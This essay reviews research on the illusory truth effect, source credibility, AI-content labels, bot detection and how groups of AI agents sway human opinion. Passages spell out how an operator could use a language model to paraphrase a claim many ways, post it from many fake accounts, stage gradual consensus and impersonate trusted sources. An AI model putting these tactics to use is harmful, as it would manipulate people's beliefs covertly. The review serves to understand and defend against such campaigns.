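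Two studies are limited evidence, and a week's delay may not always remove the differences between people. The 207 students in the first study by De keersmaecker and colleagues waited almost a week, and their scores still varied more than chance would explain. Even so, the pattern in the table makes it harder to predict who will come to believe a falsehood they see again a week later. Repetition still raises belief after a week, but if the gains are nearly the same for everyone, knowing who gains most in the first few minutes won't help with that prediction.

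### Would a better test help?

Zajdler and Schnuerch think researchers can measure these differences with a manageable number of trials if they choose the right design. They recommend recruiting from the general public and running the study online, using trivia that almost nobody knows. At first exposure, participants should sort the statements by topic or rate how interesting they are, because asking them to judge truth at that stage nearly removes the differences between people. The test should follow within minutes, after a demanding task such as a number puzzle.

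Some of this advice comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways. The median γ was 0.50 in online studies and 0.14 in laboratory studies, but the laboratory studies mostly recruited students. The advice about the first task has better support because Zajdler ran an experiment that varied only that task. Participants who sorted statements by topic had a γ of 0.61, so 17 claims per condition would be enough for a reliability of 0.75. γ was 0.04 for participants who judged truth at first exposure.

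The main evidence against this optimism comes from Calio and colleagues, who measured the same people twice. In their first experiment, 166 adults sorted 20 trivia statements by topic, did a ten-minute task, and then rated those statements and 20 new ones. About a week later, they repeated the procedure with different statements. The average effect was nearly the same both times, but people's scores in the two sessions correlated at only 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.19). In the second experiment, 116 students rated the same statements a week apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.12.

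Zajdler and Schnuerch reply that 20 claims per condition are too few, but that can't fully explain the low correlation. With 20 claims and the median γ of 0.41, reliability would be 0.63, so a stable trait should have produced a correlation of about that size. For reliability to be as low as 0.19, the top of the confidence interval, γ would have had to be about 0.15. Yet the first experiment already followed most of Zajdler and Schnuerch's advice. It was an online study in which adults aged 21 to 62 sorted obscure trivia by topic and judged it ten minutes later.

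Calio and colleagues also split each person's ratings from a single session into random halves and compared the truth effect between the halves. In the first experiment, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.11, depending on the set of statements. With γ at the median, it should have been about 0.46. Susceptibility to repetition may change from week to week, but it can't drift between random halves of the same session, so the true differences in this group must have been small compared with the noise. Zajdler and Schnuerch could not calculate γ because they did not have the raw data, but Calio and colleagues link to their data, so someone should be able to calculate it.

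*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (2026), a preprint by De keersmaecker, Wiernik, Roets and Unkelbach, provides stronger support for stable differences. They tested 543 people in Belgium and the UK in five sessions over 33 days, collecting 200 truth judgments from each. Repetition consistently increased some people's belief more than others'. Many had stable increases close to zero, relatively few had large ones, and nobody seemed to become meaningfully more doubtful through repetition. The differences were associated with a trait called Preference for Fluency, presumably a liking for things that are easy to process, although an earlier version of the preprint's abstract describes that link as modest.

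The two sets of results may be compatible. If half of those 200 judgments were of repeated statements, each person made 100 judgments per condition. Even with γ as low as 0.15, the expected reliability would then be 0.53, compared with 0.18 for 20 claims per condition. That many judgments would have revealed differences that Calio and colleagues could not detect.

But the preprint provides evidence of a stable response only to very recent repetition. According to Calio and colleagues, only a very brief distraction separated reading a statement from judging it. This gives good reason to think that the people who respond most within minutes will do so again next month, but it doesn't establish whether the same people respond most to a claim they last saw a week ago. The estimates in the table suggest that people may differ little by then.

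The design advice also has a drawback for research on social platforms. The differences between people are clearest for trivia that nobody knows, and Zajdler and Schnuerch found them to be much smaller for facts that most people know. Several of the online studies with a very low γ used headlines or familiar facts, or asked for truth judgments at the start. In one experiment, Pennycook and colleagues mixed obscure trivia with a few obvious truths and absurd falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. The value of γ was about 0.03 for the full set and about 0.32 for the obscure trivia alone. The best way to rank people is therefore to quiz them on things they have no opinion about, minutes after they have read half of the statements. A high score may be a poor guide to how the same person reacts to repeated claims about vaccines or migrants.

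Heavier repetition could restore the differences. Most experiments repeat a statement only once, and Zajdler and Schnuerch suggest that several repetitions, spaced over time, would produce larger average effects and therefore more variation between people. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be worth testing because critics of bots worry about repeated exposure over weeks.

Asking people how susceptible they are probably wouldn't work. In one experiment in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, participants' predictions of how much repetition would influence them were not significantly related to their truth effect, measured after two days. Scores after two days are likely to be unreliable, so this is weak evidence that people lack insight into their own susceptibility. On average, though, participants underestimated the effect of repetition, and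 more so for themselves than for others.

### Belief in false claims is a different trait

Traits are much better at predicting who believes false claims at first sight. Edelson and colleagues conclude from their review that cognitive ability, an analytic thinking style and a habit of scrutinising information all offer some protection. People who know less about health and basic science are more likely to believe COVID-19 misinformation. People who are good with percentages and probabilities are better at telling true news from false.

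Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,025 Italians. Each person judged whether six headlines on the war in Ukraine, climate change or vaccination were real or fake. People with right-wing, populist or conspiracist views did worse, as did people with a low need for cognition or a low need for closure. These links emerged even though six answers per person make for a crude test.

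Bertram, Lalot and colleagues expected trusting people to call more statements true, but found no sign of this in three studies with 679 participants (*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, 2025). Participants did differ in how many statements they called true. In the first study, they called about 19 of 37 ambiguous statements true on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would have been about 3.

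First-sight belief is also easier to measure than the effect of repetition. If someone rates 40 new claims on a seven-point scale, the noise in their average rating has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. If 20 of the 40 claims are repeats and the researcher subtracts the average for new claims from the average for repeats, that standard deviation doubles to 0.47 points. This may be part of why researchers find more links with belief than with the repetition effect.

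The evidence on particular traits gives little reason to expect the two kinds of susceptibility to go together. If they did, a short headline quiz could stand in for a long repetition experiment.

| Trait | Judging claims at first sight | Gain from repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Higher ability goes with less belief in misinformation (Edelson and colleagues) | No link in three studies (De keersmaecker and colleagues) |
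| Analytic thinking | Some protection (Edelson and colleagues) | No consistent link (De keersmaecker and colleagues) |
| Need for cognition | People low in it are worse at telling real news from fake (Bertolotti and colleagues) | People high in it are more likely to show the effect (Zajdler and colleagues) |
| Need for closure | People low in it are worse at telling real news from fake (Bertolotti and colleagues) | People high in it gain more (Stump and colleagues); no link in one study (De keersmaecker and colleagues) |

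For the last two traits, the quiz and the repetition experiment give opposite results. The comparison is imperfect because one column comes mostly from news and health claims and the other mostly from trivia, and the findings on repetition are fragile. But there are good reasons why the two might differ.

The first possible explanation is memory. Edelson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fazio and Marsh in which children heard stories containing errors and later answered factual questions. Children aged about seven and a half repeated more of the errors than six-year-olds. Older children know more, but they also remember more of what they hear, whether or not it is true. Something similar could explain why people who enjoy thinking are good at spotting fake news and yet are more swayed by repetition.

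Another reason is that the two tests measure different things. A headline quiz like the one in Italy measures discernment, or how well a person tells true claims from false ones. If half of the six headlines are fake, someone who calls them all real gets three right, and so does someone who calls them all fake. Repetition mostly raises belief in true and false claims alike, so it could make a person believe more falsehoods without changing their discernment score.

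The rating scale also limits how much repetition can raise the ratings of people who already tend to believe new claims. Tom rated new false claims at 6 out of 7, so repetition could add one point at most. Rosa started at 4 and could gain up to three. Across many people, this limit alone would tend to make the most credulous look the least affected by repetition.

A platform that used a headline quiz to choose which users to protect from repeated falsehoods could miss people like Rosa. It would also select people who dislike effortful thinking, although Zajdler and colleagues found them less likely to show any effect of repetition. A repetition test would miss Tom, who would score zero although he believes the false claims most.

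## Does source credibility protect people when the speaker is a bot or a language model?

Most of the experiments described so far did not attribute their claims to a particular source, but a post on a platform appears under a name that readers may trust, distrust or not recognise. If distrust cancelled the effect of repetition, an account that everyone knew to be a bot could not make its claims more believable by repeating them. Rosa, whose belief rises with repetition, would then be at risk only from accounts she trusted or no longer remembered distrusting.

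### Remembering who said it

In four experiments reported in *Dissociation of processes in belief* (1992), Begg, Anas and Farinacci paired statements with sources that participants had reason to think truthful or untruthful. A person who later judges such a statement may recollect who said it and answer accordingly. Someone who doesn't recollect the source may still find the statement familiar and take that as a sign of truth. Recollection and familiarity both favour "true" if the source was honest, but recollection favours "false" if the source was a liar, which lets a researcher measure the two separately.

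Let R be the chance that someone recollects the source and uses it. Let F be the chance that, failing that, the statement feels familiar enough to pass as true. People should then answer "true" at these rates:

honest source: R + (1 − R) × F

liar: (1 − R) × F

The difference between the two rates is R, and F follows from the second line. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people call 72% of the honest source's old statements true, 52% of the liar's and 50% of new ones. R is then 0.20 and F is 0.65. These people recollect the source one time in five, yet they still call the liar's old statements true slightly more often than new ones. They would need to recollect the source about 23% of the time for repetition to stop helping the liar.

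Begg and colleagues found that people rated a liar's repeated statements as truer than new ones unless the sources were especially memorable. Conditions that made it harder for people to control their answers weakened recollection but not familiarity.

Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, describe a similar result from a 1998 experiment by Law. Participants read marketing claims, such as that British Airways had flown the most transcontinental passengers. Some claims supposedly came from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, and others from an untrustworthy one, such as a TV commercial. Fifteen minutes later, participants judged the claims with no source attached. They believed the trustworthy source more when they remembered where the claims came from, but when they had forgotten, they rated the untrustworthy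 source's claims as truer than new claims.

Forgetting who made a claim doesn't always help a deceptive speaker, though. In an experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, participants read statements from a trustworthy source and from an advertiser. When they couldn't remember a statement's source, they tended to guess the advertiser. This is a sensible defence, but only for people who know an advertiser was among the speakers. Someone who thinks a feed contains only ordinary people has no reason to make that guess.

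The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues includes 16 estimates from experiments that gave people a reason to distrust a source at first exposure, for example by having one speaker say only false things. The average effect of repetition was −0.21 (95% interval −0.44 to 0.02), compared with 0.43 when people had no cue about truth and 0.64 when the source was reliable. People therefore believed the distrusted source's repeated statements no more than new ones, and perhaps slightly less. The main text gives −0.73 for unreliable sources, but that is the difference from having no cue.

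Credibility can thus cancel the gain from repetition. But these experiments tested it under ideal conditions, since a rule such as "this speaker is always wrong" is simple, certain and easy to remember. Few accounts on a platform are wrong about everything, and those that are don't disclose it.

### When the source is on the screen

Nadarevic and colleagues showed any source alongside the statement being judged, so participants didn't have to remember it. In one experiment, 91 Norwegian students rated how interesting 30 statements on social issues were, with no sources shown. After a short puzzle, they rated the truth of those statements and 30 new ones from 1 to 6. Some statements appeared with an expert source such as the University of Oslo, some with an unknown layperson such as a restorer called Ingvild Fosse, and some with no source.

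In two later experiments, participants recruited at a German university saw headlines laid out like Facebook posts. The headlines carried the name and logo of either a well-known news outlet or an invented one, such as "KKN" in place of CNN. The table shows differences in average truth ratings.

| Participants and material | Credible minus doubtful source | Repeated minus new |
|---|---|---|
| 91 students, plain statements | 0.67 | 0.17 |
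| 64 people, Facebook-style headlines | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 80 people, Facebook-style headlines | 0.28 | 0.54 |

In each experiment, a doubtful source lowered belief, but repetition raised belief by about as much as it did for a trusted source. In the last experiment, participants rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from real ones. Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that the source mattered more in the other two experiments because some statements had no source, which drew attention to the sources of the others.

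These results seem to contradict the meta-analysis, but the designs differ. Participants first read each statement without a source, so they had no reason to discount it at that point. This is like hearing a rumour of unknown origin and later seeing a dubious outlet post it. The experiments summarised by Ye and colleagues are closer to one distrusted account repeating itself, and there the gain disappeared as long as people remembered whom to distrust.

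Participants rated the trustworthiness of the invented outlets at 3.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.0 for the real ones. Yet they believed headlines from invented outlets about as much as headlines with no source (3.43 and 3.49). Attributing headlines to laypeople did reduce belief, from 4.17 to 3.88. The samples were small and mostly students, but these results suggest that someone who invents a news site is not detectably less likely to be believed than someone who posts anonymously.

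Claims that readers see first also have an advantage. In the last experiment, some headlines reappeared with one word changed so that they contradicted the original. For example, people who had read that Turkey produces 70% of the world's hazelnuts might later read that Italy does. Participants rated these altered headlines lower than new ones (3.14 against 3.37), even when the headlines carried a trusted outlet's logo. Software can post within seconds of an event, so its false claims could reach readers first and make a reputable outlet's correction look false.

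### The sleeper effect

If people forget the source faster than the message, a claim they once dismissed could gain influence over time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message moves someone's attitude by 12 points, and knowing that it came from a liar moves it back by 10. If the message loses 10% of its influence each week and the knowledge of its source loses half, the net shift is 2 points at first, 5.8 after a week and 7.2 after two. It peaks at about 7.5 after three weeks, then shrinks as the message fades.

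*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called this effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and reported 16 experiments testing when it occurs. The experiments produced it reliably when participants noted the message's main arguments, learned only afterwards that they should discount the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was.

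A later meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), supports part of this. It found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had a strong initial effect. The growth was larger when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for discounting it came after the message.

Feeds normally show the account's name above the post, so a reader who distrusts the account does so before reading. That should keep sleeper effects small. However, a reader may learn that an account was a bot only when the platform removes it, weeks after reading its posts. In that case, the people most affected might be those who had thought hardest about the posts. This would fit the finding by Zajdler and colleagues that people who enjoy thinking are more likely to show an effect of repetition.

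Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea in five experiments in China, which Petrova (2025) describes in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. In the first, 503 participants rated health headlines, some of which began with a word such as "Shocking!". The sensational opening made the headlines less believable at first. When participants rated the headlines again 54 days later, without those words, belief in the ones that had originally included them had risen. The other experiments waited two weeks and found the same pattern. In one, belief rebounded even among participants reminded of the original wording, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone. Part of the rise may be an ordinary effect of repetition, since participants had already seen the claims at least once. The headlines were also all true, so participants who came to believe them ended up better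 informed.

Warnings on false news have the same problem. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that labelling false political headlines briefly reduced belief in them, but that two weeks later people believed them again and favoured the ones that suited their party. Labels may therefore need to appear every time a claim does, which is difficult when the claim moves between platforms.

The persuasive effect of talking to a chatbot fades over several months, which limits how large a sleeper effect could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation. In two of the studies, the average shift in attitude had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for people who had talked to an AI, and from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4 for those who had talked to a human. Forgetting the source can only restore whatever is left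 of the message, and after several months there was little left. A sleeper effect could still matter over a few weeks, for instance before an election.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

If people treat AI as a doubtful source, labelling its output should make them more careful. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it, and US legislators have proposed similar rules. Whether labels work seems to depend on what researchers measure.

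People often rate a message or its source lower when they think it comes from AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which participants found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially if the supposed human was an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages that they thought came from an AI rather than from an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In a third, disclosing that the source was an AI made it seem less competent but changed neither the rated quality of the advice nor people's intention to use it.

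A message that gets a low rating may still persuade people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about who wrote it.

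The message raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a 95% interval of −1.73 to 1.96). At the bottom of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the message's effect. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so these results weren't caused by people ignoring the label.

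Compared with younger participants, older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. But this result was only just significant after the researchers corrected for testing several traits. It also doesn't show that a label would protect older users on a platform, where human posts carry no "human expert" label for comparison.

Both labels described the writer as an expert, so the experiment did not test whether people discount messages from anonymous bots. The messages relied on evidence, which readers may find convincing whoever presents it. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label might matter more if a model wrote in a personal, human-sounding style, as a bot posing as a neighbour would.

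Labels might even make matters worse. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people correct and incorrect science texts, with and without a notice that AI had written them. The notice made the correct texts less credible. It often made the incorrect ones more credible, according to a report in The Debrief, perhaps because some readers treat a machine as objective. If this holds up, labels would defeat their own purpose. Labelling some posts could also lead readers to assume that humans wrote the rest, which would benefit any operator who ignores the labelling rule.

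### Arguing with a machine

Unlike a static message, a bot can reply to its reader. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs...* (2025), Boissin and colleagues tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. They had a model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that each of them held. They introduced the model to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. The conversations reduced belief by about the same amount either way, which suggests that the arguments caused the reduction.

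The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, got a different result in experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases and always argued against their view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They may have seen little point in objecting, since participants in pilot studies described AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance.

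The two results may differ because the studies compared the AI with different kinds of people. Boissin and colleagues used a human expert, as Gallegos and colleagues did, while Tomaino used a fellow participant with no special standing. People may take an AI about as seriously as an expert and more seriously than a stranger. The topics also differed. Few people care much about when to exercise, but those who believe a conspiracy theory often care about it.

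A bot on a platform usually pretends to be an ordinary person. If Tomaino is right, this somewhat reduces its influence in a one-to-one argument, because people push back against another person. But the disguise has advantages, mainly that many accounts can seem to agree, which an openly labelled chatbot could not imitate.

Suspecting a hidden motive reduces persuasion more than being told that the speaker is an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced persuasion by more than a quarter, and the people who read it pushed back more during the conversation. The experiments on unreliable sources had a similar result, and there too people had a specific reason to expect falsehoods. Most of the persuasive effect in the ChatGPT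 study still remained, and the warning would reduce persuasion by a truthful model just as much.

### Who can recognise a bot

Readers can discount a bot only if they recognise it. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, an AI wrote every message, but only 31% of participants who saw no label thought so. Another 39% thought a human had written the message, and the rest weren't sure.

Accounts offer clues that a single text doesn't, such as a profile picture and past posts, but people still judge them poorly. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), a 2026 article on the Ukrainian site Texty, summarises a 2023 Indiana University study in which people struggled to tell real online activity from artificial and overrated their ability to do so. They also overestimated how common bots are and thought other people were more vulnerable to bots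 than they were.

In *Duped by Bots* (2022), Kenny, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people whether each of 50 Twitter profiles belonged to a human or a bot. Participants were only modestly accurate and tended to answer "human". Those who scored higher on analytical reasoning did better, but those who reported more experience of social media did worse. Participants were also more likely to miss bots whose politics matched their own. These were exploratory analyses, and the profiles date from before bots could use capable language models. Today's bots are presumably harder to recognise, and it isn't clear that the same people would still have an advantage.

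Analytical thinkers are also less likely to believe false claims at first sight, so the people who miss bots may overlap with people like Tom. There is no similar reason to expect an overlap with people like Rosa, because analytical thinking doesn't consistently predict how much repetition increases belief.

### When people start to doubt everything

People who know that much of what they read could be artificial might trust less of it. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested this with 897 Canadian adults. Some of them watched videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. They then judged whether news items were real or false. The videos made people more likely to call news false, but no better at telling which news was false.

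This is a poor trade-off. Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true stories and 30% of false ones, but after a warning accepts only 58% and 20%. By the usual statistical measure, the reader is no better at telling true stories from false ones. In a feed with 90 true stories and 10 false ones, the reader now rejects about 11 more true stories to avoid one more false one.

Pfänder and Altay found that people already err towards doubting true news. Extra suspicion makes this error worse. According to the article on Texty, someone who dislikes an opponent's argument can also use suspicion as an excuse to ignore it, by calling the account a bot.

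General doubt might still make people trust familiar claims less. In the experiments by Orchinik and colleagues, repetition raised belief much less in a feed that was mostly false, and people who think their feed is unreliable may react similarly. But the participants in those experiments could see that the headlines were poor. A video about what AI can do gives people no information about how unreliable their own feed is, and Tulin and colleagues did not test the effect of repetition.

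### When the source is hidden, faked or forgotten

The model used by Begg and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much source credibility protects people on a platform. To discount a bot's claim, a reader must recognise the account as a bot and remember this when judging the claim later. Suppose 31% of readers recognise it, as in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, and half of those remember. R is then about 0.16. With F at 0.65, as before, people would call about 55% of the bot's repeated claims true, compared with 50% of new claims. If everyone who recognised the bot also remembered, the figure would be about 45%, and people would no longer believe the bot's repeated claims more often than new ones.

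Even this calculation overstates the protection that source credibility gives, because it assumes that readers who recognise a bot treat its claims as false. The participants who believed the AI label were persuaded about as much as everyone else. They had been told that the AI was an expert. A known propaganda account would surely persuade people less, but few operators would label their accounts as propaganda.

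A faked source can leave readers undefended and also increase their belief in a claim. In the Norwegian experiment, an expert name raised belief by 0.38 points compared with no name, about twice as much as repetition did. An account that successfully impersonates a university or a newspaper therefore benefits from readers' good habit of checking who is speaking. Careful readers may be more vulnerable to this than careless ones because they pay more attention to the name.

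Source credibility protects people best when they know that a source is unreliable before they read its claim, and judge the claim soon afterwards. Its protection also depends on whether the user notices who is speaking, recognises a fake and remembers that later. A standard test of the illusory truth effect measures none of these, because its statements have no speaker. The same bot could therefore mislead two people with the same score to different degrees.

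## Does the repetition effect carry over to bot accounts and AI-generated posts?

In a typical repetition experiment, a researcher asks people to read the same unsigned sentence twice. A bot operator can ask a language model to write one claim in fifty ways, then post each version from a different account with a convincing picture. Users may scroll past all fifty posts. Any of these differences could change how effective repetition is and whom it affects most.

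### Rewording the claim

Ye and colleagues compared experiments that repeated statements verbatim with experiments that repeated only the gist in new words. The average effect was 0.36 for verbatim repetition and 0.63 for reworded claims. The higher figure comes from only 16 estimates and the difference is not statistically significant, so the results don't show that paraphrases work better. But there is no sign that they work worse, so a bot operator could probably reword a claim without weakening the effect.

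The result also suggests that much of the repetition effect depends on meaning, as the referential theory predicts. If the effect came mainly from having processed the same words before, rewording should weaken it. Ye and colleagues cite Udry and Barber, who argue that the meaning has to stay the same, so a statement that mentions the same things but connects them differently should not gain from the earlier one. The altered hazelnut headline fits this, since Nadarevic and colleagues found that people believed such headlines less than new ones.

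Language models are good at rewording a message without changing its meaning. *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, which tested reworded messages from real US disinformation campaigns, reports that the rewording made people think more of the public agreed with the claims and also raised belief in them. Rewording may also avoid the suspicion that Koch and Zerback noticed in readers who saw one sentence up to seven times, because seven versions in different words look less like a campaign.

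This evidence doesn't establish whether verbatim and paraphrased repetition affect the same people. People who respond to how easy the words are to read might believe a claim much more after verbatim repetition but only slightly more after a paraphrase, while people who read for meaning might believe it more after either. If so, people's ranking on a test that repeats sentences word for word would differ from their ranking by susceptibility to a feed full of paraphrases, even if the average effect were identical.

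### One voice or many?

Bots can also make one operator look like many people. People often treat agreement as a sign of truth, so a claim that seems popular may be more believable than familiarity alone would make it. The extra accounts matter only if readers respond differently to three people making a claim than to one person making it three times.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested the effect of repeating opinions. In one study, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open space from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Each student read either one comment from a man named Jim, three comments from Jim, or the same three comments from three different men. In another study, 60 students read comments from employees of the music company Napster who wanted to hire a chief executive from outside.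 The students then estimated how much the wider group agreed.

| Average estimate | One person, one comment | One person, three comments | Three people, one comment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners who support open space | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Napster employees' support for an outsider (1–7) | 3.40 | 4.80 | 4.85 |
| Own likelihood of recommending an outsider (1–7) | 3.45 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

In the study of homeowners, Jim alone raised the estimate about 60% as much as three men did. In the Napster study, one insistent employee had as much influence as three. *Popular opinion not always so popular* (2008), a University of Michigan press release, sums up the work by saying that a single repeated opinion has "nearly as much influence" as the same opinion from several people. That summary fits the Napster study better than the homeowner study.

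Most of these students correctly remembered how many people had spoken, and in both studies the results held when the researchers counted only those students. In a further study, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 students an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party. For half of them, the page showed the email three times, as if the software had repeated it. These students estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the writer, compared with 38% among students who saw the email once. The gap remained among the 271 students who knew that there was one writer and that the copies were identical.

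Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. They argue that repeating an opinion makes it come to mind more easily, and that people mistake this ease for having heard it from many people. In another experiment, students who had read three comments about open space recognised related words, such as "tree" and "nature", faster than students who had read one. But the difference in speed accounted for less than a fifth of the difference in their estimates. Familiarity probably plays a part, though this experiment doesn't show that it is the main cause.

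These studies measured how popular an opinion seemed, not whether a claim seemed true. Two others come closer to measuring the latter. In *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence in the accuracy of eyewitnesses*, Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) showed people a video of a crime, then gave them reports containing misleading claims from either one eyewitness or three. Repeated claims misled people more, however many eyewitnesses made them. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) varied whether several sources that agreed had relied on separate evidence or on a single original source. People were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even just after saying that independent evidence was more believable. Readers who make the same mistake on a platform will count one operator's fifty accounts as fifty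 separate reports.

This suggests that an operator can make a claim familiar largely by repeating it from one account. Extra accounts may be more useful for reaching new people and for hiding the campaign from readers who would resent hearing the same claim repeatedly from one stranger.

A single account that repeats itself probably has limited influence. Weaver and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which a student who gave three arguments for compulsory final exams persuaded other students no more than a student who gave one. Weaver and colleagues suggest that those students already knew most of their peers opposed the exams, so they could discount the repetition. If so, a single account should most influence what people think strangers believe about a new issue, and least influence what they think their own friends believe.

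### When several AI agents agree

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of AI agents can exert social pressure on people, as human groups can. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other.

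When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale. People who faced a single agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did, although people felt more pressure to agree with five. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt like an attack on people's freedom to choose, and that some held more firmly to their own views.

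The extra influence seems to have come from social pressure. People found the arguments about equally convincing however many agents delivered them, and they did not see agreement between the agents as stronger evidence. A few described feeling left out, and one compared the agents to a high school clique. The design encouraged this, because a host agent, which an ordinary feed does not have, pointed out when the others agreed. One participant said this "for a split second made me feel like an outsider".

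The experiment had about 30 people in each group, so it provides little evidence about who yields most. Younger people moved more towards the position of three agents, by about 0.03 points per year of age, which would be roughly half a point between a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old. This trend didn't appear with one agent or five. Education was related only to how much pressure people felt from a single agent, and never to how much they changed their opinions. The results therefore don't support the claim in Song and colleagues' discussion that less educated people are also more susceptible to several agents.

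Agreement between AI agents may influence people more on questions of fact. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 127 people discussed one factual question and one question of values in a group chat with three agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For the rest, the chat began with one agent disagreeing, and then the other two switched sides one after the other.

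On the factual question, unanimous opposition produced the fastest and largest changes, between 0.68 and 1.06 standard deviations larger than among people who watched the agents change sides. On the question of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include people who became more committed to their original view. On the measure that tracks direction, the difference was about four points on a 100-point scale and just missed statistical significance. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected that the agents were working together, and held their original view more firmly.

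People who watched the agents change sides ended up more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter, by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee think that gradual agreement can feel like mounting evidence even when there is no new evidence. A group of bots could easily fake this kind of gradual agreement.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with known answers, so it could identify when following AI advisers was a mistake. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. On most measures, people with more advisers did not rely on them more. In the income task, people who first disagreed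 with the advice switched 54% of the time with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five, but these differences were not significant.

Agreement among the advisers mattered much more than their number. The table shows the results for people with three advisers.

| Task | Switched to the panel's answer: all three agreed | Switched: two against one | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong: all three agreed | Kept it: two against one |
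|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

The left half of the table partly reflects good sense, because the advisers reasoned in somewhat different ways and so were more likely to be right when they all agreed. The right half shows the harm of following them when they were wrong. On the income task, people who had the correct answer gave it up about four times in five when three advisers were unanimously wrong, but only two times in five when one adviser sided with them. Since Tsuchiya and Baba let agreement arise naturally instead of assigning it at random, the unanimous cases may also have differed in other ways, such as looking easier than they were.

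The effect of a lone ally suggests that a fake consensus on a platform is vulnerable, because real users can reply and a single visible objection may undo much of its influence. A campaign would need to outnumber or discourage objectors, or choose subjects on which nobody bothers to object.

An operator might also use bots as an audience. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI system urge 480 Japanese adults to eat more healthily. For some of them, a second AI agent joined the chat as a fellow listener. It expressed doubt at first, and in some chats it accepted the advice halfway through. People who had chatted with the second agent beforehand and then saw it accept the advice changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who saw it continue to express doubt.

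The title suggests that a persuaded listener helps the persuader, but the comparison with people who had no fellow listener gives a weaker result. Going by the published differences, people who had chatted earlier with a Yuu that was then persuaded moved about 0.27 points more than people with no listener. People who had a persuaded Yuu but no earlier chat moved about 0.16 points less. Neither difference was significant. A listener who stayed doubtful did significantly reduce the change, by 0.36 points compared with having no listener, and the message it undermined was sound advice about food. On this evidence, fake accounts may be more effective at undermining somebody else's message than at promoting their own.

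### What a swarm might add

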